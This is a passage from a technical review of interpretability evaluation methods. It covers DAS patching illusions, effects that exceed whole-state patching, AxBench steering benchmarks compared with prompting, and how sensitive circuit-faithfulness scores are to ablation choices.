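One team entered the concept track of the 2025 shared task. Arad and colleagues report that it extended DAS with non-linear steps during training. One version passed the features through a small neural network, and a simpler one squashed them into a fixed range. When tested on Llama with facts about cities, the simpler version raised IIA from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The small network did about as well. The gains were at most four points on multiple-choice questions, and there was no gain on the carry.

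Arad and colleagues call the gains significant but warn that a flexible featurizer might learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network. They were referring to a result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that researchers can match any network to any program perfectly if they allow any reversible transformation. The proof makes fairly weak assumptions, including that different inputs produce different hidden vectors. Roughly, each vector still identifies its input, so a flexible enough transformation can compute the variable from the vector and present it as a coordinate, and the researcher then wrongly credits that computation to the network.

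This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% IIA on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. They also got near-perfect matches in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. But as training went on, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the transformation therefore carries some information, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh it against accuracy.

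Their proof does not apply to linear transformations, which standard DAS uses. But the worry about DAS is older and arises even with a single direction.

### A route the network normally leaves unused

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can succeed by opening a route that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input. On input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is

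0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The third value carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so they call it disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

We now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that weights the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) on the original input and (5, 0, 5) on the counterfactual. The first value differs by 4, and the patch splits this difference evenly between the first two values, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the input, even though the patch didn't change the third value, which carries the signal.

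Such combinations should be easy to find in a transformer. A feedforward block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal values but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions inside it are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find the signal for whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. They trained it once inside a feedforward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once on the hidden vector that runs between layers. They measured how far each patch moved the logit difference towards the other name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

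| Patch | Shift in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feedforward block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feedforward block: same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feedforward block: everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| Hidden vector: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Hidden vector: same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Hidden vector: everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |

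They conclude that the direction in the feedforward block is an illusion, because most of its effect depends on a part that can't influence the output, and copying the entire block does nothing useful. They accept the direction in the hidden vector as faithful. For that direction, they count whatever the name-mover heads can't read as disconnected.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed DAS, showed that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the toy network, everyone agrees that the third value carries the signal. But the direction along it also has a disconnected part, because a change in the third value can cancel a change in the second. Without that part, the patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. Makelov and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote,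 noting that rotating the hidden layer swaps the illusory and faithful directions.

Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They often see an IIA of around 85% in their own work, so in their view a method that finds a direction that changes 4% of answers has found nothing. The logit measure can also make a trivial effect look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured shift is about 50%, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually work together on a task, and that three components with shifts of about 50% would be enough to change the answer.

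Another experiment used DAS directions to change facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The directions changed many answers, but the effect again vanished without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues reply that Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so it could succeed by overfitting.

Both sides conclude that the feedforward block carries hardly any information about the position of the names, so they are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest. They disagree about whether DAS was misleading there or had simply found nothing. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which raises doubts about DAS.

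### A part that moves the output more than the whole

The rows for the hidden vector contain another oddity, which neither side of the exchange discussed. The direction that both sides accept shifts the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the entire hidden vector, which contains that direction, shifts it by only 123.6%. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) try to explain such cases and establish how much of the effect belongs to the network.

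Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching as their reference. It copies the complete hidden vector at the place where the learned direction acts. Because it involves no training, it transfers whatever the network computed there and adds nothing. At the last hidden vector before the output, its effect is known in advance. The output depends only on that vector, so copying it has the same effect as replacing the entire input. They call the size of this effect T and use it as their unit. Earlier in the network, whole-state patching usually produces only a fraction of T, and they have to measure that fraction.

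The explanation for the excess is a short piece of algebra. Let Δ be the difference between the two hidden vectors, and let w be the gradient of the output. Patching along a direction v of length 1 moves the vector by (v·Δ)v, so to first order

effect of patching along v = (w·v)(v·Δ)

effect of patching everything = w·Δ

If perpendicular directions together cover the whole space, their effects add up to w·Δ. One direction can therefore have an effect of +3 when the whole has an effect of +1, if the others contribute −2. Something close to this happened in one of their examples, where Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge a movie review. A single DAS direction in the last hidden vector moved the answer by 2.98 T.

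Suppose two inputs differ only in the first of two coordinates, Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both coordinates, w = (1, 1). Copying the whole vector has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92, or 1.21. Copying only along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole vector because it also moves the vector 0.35 along the second coordinate, where the inputs don't differ. Copying along the perpendicular direction as well would cancel that change.

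So the larger effect doesn't show that the direction isolates the concept better. The direction along Δ, which is exactly where the inputs differ, has an effect of 1. If the output depended only on the second coordinate, with w = (0, 1), copying both coordinates would not change the output, but the halfway direction would still have an effect of 0.5. This would be a pure case of the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe, because the first coordinate would be disconnected from the output and the second would be dormant.

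The possible excess depends on the angle θ between Δ and w. When all pairs of inputs share one w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole, is ½(1 + 1/cos θ). On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle in the last hidden vector was 79.7°, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. The angle can be measured before any training, and it predicted the largest effect to within a few percent in most cases.

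The sum here covers parts of one vector, unlike the sums in earlier sections that fail because components compensate for one another. It is accurate in the last hidden vector, where little computation remains. The first-order value for the whole state had a median error of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model, except in Gemma-2-9B, which puts a soft cap on its final scores.

### Changing only the training objective

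The algebra shows that directions with an excess exist, but not that a method will select one. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer approaches 100%. A direction therefore gets a lower loss if intervening on it raises that probability above what the network itself would produce.

To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS twice from the same random starting directions, once with cross-entropy and once with a squared error that penalises the patch's effect for being above or below T. They did this on up to 90 tasks in 14 models with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. In the last hidden vector, some single direction could exceed T in 1,124 combinations of model and task. The cross-entropy version exceeded T in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was between 1.64 T and 3.00 T, depending on the model. The squared-error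 version's effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%.

The squared-error version was trained to produce an effect of T, so it is not surprising that it does. Many different directions have that effect, so the match doesn't show that the method found the right one. The experiment is more informative about cross-entropy. If the same network and starting points can yield an effect of either 1 T or 3 T, the larger figure can't be a measurement of the network.

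Tanyel and Ayvaz also checked whether noun changes or overfitting could explain the excess. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two sentences often differ in noun as well as in grammatical number, as with "senators" and "minister", and the change of noun might have weakened the whole-state effect. When they rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, the excess stayed about the same. Overfitting doesn't explain it either, because on RAVEL's test prompts, which were not used in training, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where a single direction could exceed it.

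Inside the network, the excess is common but mostly small. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region tested in six small models, by a median of 0.14 T. Training with a squared error that had T as its target didn't help much here, because patching a single place in the network rarely produces the full T. When the target was instead the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, the learned patch's effect stayed close to it.

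Some of the excess comes from changes in attention, as the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" shows. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, whole-state patching moved the answer by 0.09 T and the DAS direction moved it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their values from the original run, the DAS effect fell to 0.09 T. The learned direction had worked mainly by making later words attend more to "cherished", which copying the real hidden vector does not do.

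At 4,300 of the places, DAS moved the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when a second region of the sentence was patched too. These DAS effects were usually tiny, with a median of 0.04 T, but a researcher who looked only at the DAS results could mistake such a place for part of the network's own mechanism.

### CausalGym's ranking again

CausalGym's published results include whole-state patching as a baseline, so Tanyel and Ayvaz could compare it with every method. DAS beat whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and model size, and typically scored two to three times as high. Probes, the difference of averages, principal components and a clustering method beat it in a total of only 92 of 1,044 comparisons.

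They also found that CausalGym's released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the two sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. With the bug fixed, the probes and the difference of averages rose to about the level of whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS stayed above every other method. The simple methods therefore come close to the effect that the network itself produces. DAS exceeds that effect, so it comes first when methods are ranked by effect size.

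The choice of where to patch doesn't explain DAS's lead over whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz reproduced the benchmark's results in six models, then ran whole-state patching at the places where DAS did best. Whole-state patching did about as well there as at its own best places.

Another published result is a less clear example of inflation. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single sentiment direction scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4B, at a point where patching the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range from 85% to 137%. In five of the seven models they tried, the range included 100% however they calculated it.

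### What accuracy hides, and a check to report

Most of MIB's concept results, like RAVEL's, are accuracies, which depend only on which answer ranks first. Suppose the counterfactual answer starts 3 logits behind. If whole-state patching puts it 1 logit ahead and a DAS direction puts it 6 ahead, both count as correct, and accuracy doesn't reflect the extra 5 logits from DAS. If whole-state patching instead leaves the answer 1 logit behind and DAS puts it 1 ahead, the extra effect of DAS raises its accuracy and makes it look like the better method.

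Both situations are common. In the last hidden vector, DAS with cross-entropy had an effect above T in 1,103 cases. In 555 of these, its accuracy was significantly higher than that of whole-state patching. In 317, both methods had an accuracy of 100%, so accuracy could not show a difference between them. Sutter and colleagues had already noticed a similar effect, as linear transformations sometimes reached an IIA above the network's own accuracy on the task.

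This criticism doesn't apply to all of MIB's table. Whole-state patching is a fair reference when the desired answer is the network's answer on the counterfactual input, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks. But for the carry, the desired answer is 32, and copying the whole state pushes the network towards 77. The same problem arises for the position of a multiple-choice answer and for the facts about cities. DAS beats the whole vector by 78% to 49% on position, which may well be because it leaves out information that shouldn't be copied. The scores in these cases need a different reference, and nobody has yet proposed one.

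For cases where the reference does apply, Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report three things with any learned effect.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Use the place by itself or together with one other region of the same layer, whichever gives the larger effect on the training pairs.
2. Give the ratio of the learned effect to this reference. If it is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
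3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses this place.

They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. All of this takes at most five patched runs per pair of inputs, and they have released a software library for it. The check can miss effects that the network spreads over three or more regions. Its addition rule applies only to perpendicular parts of a vector, so it doesn't hold for SAE features or non-linear featurizers. Researchers can still compare those with whole-state patching.

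The check gives mixed results on Makelov and colleagues' directions. It catches the direction in the feedforward block, where copying everything has a slightly negative effect. But it also flags an excess for the direction in the hidden vector, which both sides of the exchange consider sound. In the toy network, the illusory direction and a copy of the whole hidden layer both produce an output of 5, so the ratio is exactly 1. The check misses this illusion because it measures the size of an effect, not its route.

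## Steering contests in which prompting wins

MIB compares interpretability methods with each other and with random choices. Some researchers want a harsher test. If a method correctly identifies what a network's internal directions mean, people should be able to use it to control the network better than they could with tools that involve no interpretability. The most obvious such tool is a prompt, such as a request that a chatbot talk about a bridge.

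Steering also tests prediction, because a feature's label implies what will happen when someone amplifies the feature. In 2024, Anthropic found an SAE feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. If "Golden Gate Bridge" is the right label, amplifying the feature should produce text about the bridge. It did, and for about a day the public could talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the bridge and answered as if it were the bridge. But this one success doesn't show how often labels correctly predict the effects of amplifying other features.

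*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of steering four small models toward ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga. Prompting did better than any of the interpretability methods. "Lens" methods, which translate hidden vectors into scores for words, got the topic into roughly half of the outputs without much loss of coherence, and SAEs and probes generally did worse.

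### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They used the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and intervened at two layers of each. Each of these four sites has its own list of 500 concepts, which are the labels of SAE features at that site. A language model wrote each label based on texts that activate the feature. Taking the concepts from SAE labels gives SAEs an advantage, since every concept comes with a feature that is supposed to represent it.

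The other methods need examples to learn from, so for each concept Wu and colleagues had a language model write 72 training texts that contain it and 72 that don't. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard, because they use its vocabulary in a different sense.

To test steering, they give the model everyday instructions, ten per concept, and the method has to make the model work the concept into its answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

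score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An excellent answer that never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, as does a page that only repeats the word "bridge".

The score under this rule depends heavily on the strength of the intervention, because one that is too weak leaves the concept out and one that is too strong ruins the text. Wu and colleagues try a range of strengths on half of the instructions, keep the best one, and report its score on the other half.

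The main methods are:

- Prompting. A language model writes an instruction telling Gemma to include the concept, and this goes in front of the user's request.
- Finetuning. Full finetuning changes all of the model's weights. LoRA trains small matrices that are added to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the hidden vectors.
- ReFT-r1. This trains one direction per concept, both to detect the concept and to produce text that contains it.
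- Difference of averages and linear probe. These find a direction as they do in CausalGym, here from texts with and without the concept.
- SAE. This uses the feature whose label supplied the concept.
- SAE-A. This ignores the labels and uses whichever feature best separates the training texts.

### Prompting first, SAEs far behind

The first four columns of numbers show steering scores out of 2. The last shows the average AUROC for concept detection, a separate test of whether a method can identify which texts contain the concept. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

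| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full finetuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
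| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

Prompting has the highest average score, but most of its lead comes from the 9B model. On Gemma-2-2B, it is level with LoReFT. The larger model is presumably better at following instructions, which directly helps prompting but has no obvious benefit for the other methods. SAEs average less than a fifth of prompting's score.

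The methods rank quite differently on detection. The probe is almost the best detector but the worst steering method in the table. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of mismatch the "predict/control discrepancy", a term borrowed from earlier work. "Predict" here means recognising a concept in a text. Neither column measures how well a method forecasts the size of an intervention's effect.

SAE-A chooses features with labelled data instead of relying on the automatic labels. This raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the automatic labels often point to a poor detector for the concept. But it hardly changes the steering scores, which suggests that bad labels are not the only reason SAEs steer poorly.

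### Choosing features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that AxBench picked the wrong features. People usually label a feature based on the texts that activate it, but steering depends on how the feature affects the model's output. In one of their examples, a feature in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". When they amplify it, the model writes "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

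They therefore score features by their effects. First they multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to get a list of 20 tokens that the feature should promote. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly, and check whether a token from the list becomes likely. The result is the feature's output score. The procedure is a small intervention forecast, with the list as the prediction and one run of the model as the test.

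Features that fire on the tokens in their list are mostly in the early layers, features that promote those tokens are mostly in the later layers, and few features do both.

Arad and colleagues repeated AxBench's SAE test on Gemma-2-9B and dropped features with low output scores.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, repeated | 0.293 | 0.387 |
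| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best scores are about three times AxBench's. The layer 31 score of 0.470 is higher than ReFT-r1's but lower than LoRA's, and less than half of prompting's 1.072.

Three quarters of the improvement at layer 31 was already there before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may be because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. The two teams may also have applied the features differently.

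The filter also removes concepts from the comparison, because AxBench pairs each concept with one feature. The filtered SAE scores are averages over the concepts that SAEs handle best, while the scores for LoRA and prompting are averages over all 500. A fairer comparison would score every method on the concepts that remain after filtering. The result shows that a quick test can identify features that will steer well, but not how well SAEs would do for a user who already has a concept in mind.

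Other groups have also found better ways to select features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and chose features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This beat both unselected features and the output score on all three models. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the strongest statistical association with a behaviour does not work best. SAEs often split one concept across several features, and features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour can steer about as well as the top-ranked ones.

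*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, which tried to recreate the Golden Gate demonstration in Llama-3.1 8B, found that steering several Eiffel Tower features together was only marginally better than steering a single good one. Its refined method did better than AxBench's results would suggest, but a one-line system prompt still beat it.

### A rebuttal on behalf of SAEs

The title of AxBench states that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" (SAEs). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, provided they use properly selected and labeled features.

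They take their labels from people. Users of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". Jørgensen and Hansen ran posts from eleven forums through Gemma-2-9B and treated every SAE feature as a possible detector for every tag. A feature counts as detecting a tag in a post if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each pairing of feature and tag by a version of F1, which rewards a detector for catching most of the tagged posts without flagging many others, and corrected it for how common the tag is. Three filters follow:

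1. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts.
2. Discard features with an output score, as Arad and colleagues define it, below 0.001.
3. Keep the 50 best pairings.

They then steered with each surviving feature, treating its tag as the concept, and scored the results with AxBench's judge and formula. They drew 20 instructions per feature, tried 20 strengths, and picked a strength for each feature by cross-validation. They had tuned the procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums tested whether it generalized.

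Jørgensen and Hansen plot their scores but don't list them. With tags from several of the forums, SAE steering scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, which is roughly 0.6 for this model. That is three to four times AxBench's score for SAEs, and well above its scores for difference-in-means and the linear probe. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledge that SAEs still score below prompting.

The LoRA and SAE scores are also not directly comparable, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and the SAE score comes from Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen re-ran prompting on the tags, and it scored clearly higher than on AxBench's labels, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatic description of a feature. LoRA might well have improved too. As with the output-score filter, their procedure starts from the features and finds concepts that suit them. They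 couldn't get good steering at all with Llama-3.1 8B and a different set of SAEs.

Their most useful result for judging explanations is the concept rating, which excludes fluency and instruction-following. With the original labels, SAE steering scored far below prompting on this rating, but with the new tags the gap mostly closed. So for well-chosen features, the prediction that turning up a baseball feature will produce text about baseball comes true nearly as often as the prediction that asking for baseball will. SAE steering still trails prompting mainly in fluency and instruction-following.

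This success is a little surprising, because SAE-A also chose features by how well they detect a concept, and it steered no better than the original SAE method. The difference is probably that SAE-A had to use a feature for all 500 concepts, however poor the best match, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the strongest matches. Nobody has tested this directly. The output-score filter doesn't explain the difference, since removing it changed Jørgensen and Hansen's results only modestly.

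### Steering that beats prompting

While SAE researchers looked for better features, others trained better steering directions. The table compares them on AxBench's concepts for layer 20, using scores that *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) collected or measured.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---:|---:|
| SAE | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, one direction | 0.606 | 0.892 |
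| Imitating a prompt, one layer, same push everywhere | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Imitating a prompt, one layer, push varies by token | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Imitating a prompt, all layers, push varies by token | 0.871 | 1.120 |

RePS, from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), trains the steering direction on preferences between responses, both to add a concept and to suppress it. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network that takes a description of the concept and produces the intervention, so it can also handle unseen concepts. In June 2025, it slightly outperformed prompting on concepts from its training data.

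Heyman and Vandeputte observe that a prompt, like steering, works by changing hidden vectors. To see what the prompt changes, they take an answer the model gives when prompted for some trait, run it through the model with and without the prompt, and subtract one set of hidden vectors from the other. The differences are large on some tokens and close to zero on others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount to every token.

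They therefore train an intervention with a variable push:

h → h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

The intervention pushes the hidden vector in the direction z, and the middle term, computed from that vector, determines how hard it pushes at each token. Training adjusts the intervention until the steered hidden vectors resemble the prompted ones. With such an intervention in every layer, the method scores higher than prompting on both models. It does so because its answers include the concept more often, but on the 2B model they also became noticeably less relevant to the instructions.

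The contest is close on two other benchmarks. For personality traits such as sycophancy, the same method slightly beat prompting in two models and clearly beat it in a third, at the same level of coherence. For formatting instructions, the best steering method beat prompting in two of four models and lost in the other two. In Gemma-2-9B, where it lost, steering scored 72% and prompting 86%. Combining them raised the score to 93% with almost no loss of coherence.

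Finetuning scores have also improved. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench, after choosing the learning rate for each concept based on results for the other 499 concepts. That is higher than AxBench's prompting score and every score in the table above for the same model. AxBench's baselines clearly depended on how carefully they were tuned, so being "level with LoRA" was a weaker result than it seemed.

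In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) object to another part of the procedure, the search for a good strength after training, because it takes hundreds of sampled responses for every direction and its results are sensitive to small changes. They instead train the strength together with the direction and push only on a few tokens of the prompt. This outperforms the usual practice of pushing on every token. They extended the tests to Qwen2.5-32B, which is still small by current standards.

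As of 2026, prompting no longer beats every form of steering on AxBench, though it still beats SAE features. The directions that beat prompting were trained to produce the desired text or hidden vectors, so their scores raise the same doubt as DAS scores do. Training may have found something that works without finding what the network normally uses. The most successful method also learns from prompted runs, so it needs a working prompt first.

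### Whether losing to a prompt counts against an explanation

The case for outside baselines is that interpretability researchers have promised control for years, which is only interesting if existing tools can't already provide it. Orgad and colleagues, who call for such comparisons, want insights to lead to decisions that people wouldn't have made otherwise. A steering vector that does the same job as a prompt, but less well, doesn't meet that standard. Steering also requires access to the model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release. Orgad and colleagues do allow that exploratory work has value without an immediate use.

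Jørgensen and Hansen reply that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and don't expect it to be much use in products. They value it as a causal experiment. If turning up a feature labeled "baseball" produces text about baseball, the label is more than an accident of the dataset that suggested it.

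I would put it this way if the two sides had to settle: both are right about different claims.

When prompting beats steering, it is the better tool for someone who wants text about baseball, even though it benefits from instruction training. But its win is weak evidence about whether a feature's explanation is correct. A prompt involves no claim about what any feature means, so its success can't contradict one. Suppose a feature's label is exactly right and steering with the feature scores 0.6. If the developers then train the model to follow instructions better and prompting rises from 0.7 to 1.1, steering falls further behind, but the label is as accurate as before.

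AxBench's task also suits prompting. Every concept comes as a written description that can go straight into a prompt, and nobody is trying to undo the steering. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* covers the opposite task as well, in which the model must keep a concept out of its answers while a user tries to bring it back. The paper's trained directions withstood attacks that defeated instructions in the prompt.

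Researchers can still learn something about explanations from prompting if they use it as a reference for the network's own behaviour, much as Tanyel and Ayvaz use whole-state patching. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far steered hidden vectors were from prompted ones, on a scale where 1 is the distance with no steering. This measure shows differences between methods that a steering score alone would not. When Llama-3.2-3B was steered towards sycophancy, the single-layer methods left it further from its prompted state than no steering did (a distance above 1) at the layer where they intervened, although later layers partly corrected this. From layer 10 onwards, Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method came closer to the prompted state than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

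### Finding out what failed

A low steering score can have at least four causes, and only some of them count against the explanation.

The feature may have little effect on the output, like the one that fires on "primary". Its label can accurately describe what activates it, but the steering forecast fails because the forecaster assumed that a feature produces whatever it detects. The SAE may also have no feature for the concept.

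The label may be wrong or too broad. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans, including coffee beans, so amplifying it only sometimes produced mentions of coffee. Jørgensen and Hansen partly separated this problem from the previous one by comparing randomly chosen features with those their procedure selected, using the original automatic labels for both. The selected features still steered better, so some of their improvement came from the features and not from the new labels.

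SAE steering may perform poorly because of the steering operation. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025) reports that holding an SAE feature at a constant strength often makes the model repeat a single word. Letting the strength decay from token to token reduced the repetition, and a feature associated with reasoning then did better than a difference of average activations on mathematical problems. But the operation can't account for most of the gap in AxBench. Adding one fixed direction at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B scores 0.191 when the direction comes from an SAE and 0.903 when it comes from imitating a prompt. Varying the intervention by token barely changes the second score.

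Finally, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may be wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen list cases where it gave a score of 0 even though the concept was clearly present. A feature tagged "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and one tagged "training" made it draw a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. In a small trial, Danish students gave some answers higher ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear evidence that the judge's scores were biased towards one steering method.

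The formula can also give a correct prediction a total score of 0. Jørgensen and Hansen turned up a "China" feature and asked the model for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. It recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall. The judge gave this 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so the total was 0. The steering failed as control because the user asked about Alabama, even though the label "China" predicted the feature's effect very accurately.

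## How far rankings depend on the choice of intervention

Steering scores depend on a judge and a formula. Patching and ablation scores depend on what replaces a removed value, which counterfactual inputs are used, how the output is measured and how many examples are averaged over. Scores vary a great deal with these choices. Rankings of methods seem to vary less, but they can also change. If another reasonable choice would have put a different method first, the ranking partly reflects how the benchmark was set up.

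### What replaces the removed value

A circuit's faithfulness score can depend heavily on how the intervention is done. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes to the procedure. The score fell when they replaced heads with their values on a single counterfactual sentence instead of an average over many, and it rose when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same.

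Miller and colleagues give the example of a small network, compiled with Tracr, that reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same on every input. Zeroing that connection destroys the information, but patching it with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier comparison of three search methods had used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, although the methods searched by patching. Miller and colleagues used the same intervention for both, and adapted two of the methods to score connections. All three methods then tied, each recovering the circuit perfectly.

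Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that replacing a component's output deletes the information it carried about the input and may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting misleading information. To reduce the spoofing, they replace the output with a constant trained to do as little damage as possible. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the name task, this does 11% of the damage of zeroing and 33% of the damage of mean ablation. None of the three replacements carries information about the input, so the extra damage from zeroing and mean ablation must come from spoofing.

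The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson ranked components by how much damage each kind of ablation caused, then compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual patching. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, about 0.83 for averages and for values from random inputs, and 0.91 for the trained constants.

The choice of intervention can also change how good a circuit looks. With trained constants as replacements, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand, so the hand-made circuit looks fairly good. With the other replacements, automatically found circuits had 84–85% less loss than the hand-made one, and fewer edges. Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, trained constants, because people who had studied the model closely probably did find the important parts.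 But a trained constant can also help a circuit in a way the network never does. Mueller and colleagues include such constants in MIB as one option for finding circuits.

Even so, the order of the search methods was stable. Uniform gradient sampling, which Li and Janson introduced in the same paper, found the best circuits on both of their tasks with all four replacements they tried. However, they compared it with older methods, not with EAP-IG.

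### Counterfactual inputs and output measures

Zhang and Nanda tested two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping the key word for a similar one and adding random noise to its vector. In the search for layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did. On the name task, the two corruptions picked out different heads. By some measures, noise even made a head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name appear harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the network into unfamiliar states.

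The choice of counterfactual sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four kinds of counterfactual for finding the circuits in a protein model that detect repeated segments. The researchers tested circuits found with one kind on the others and concluded that the choice affects a circuit's compactness more than the mechanism it captures.

An output measure can miss a component entirely. With swapped names, Zhang and Nanda detected both of GPT-2's negative name movers using logit difference but only one using probability.

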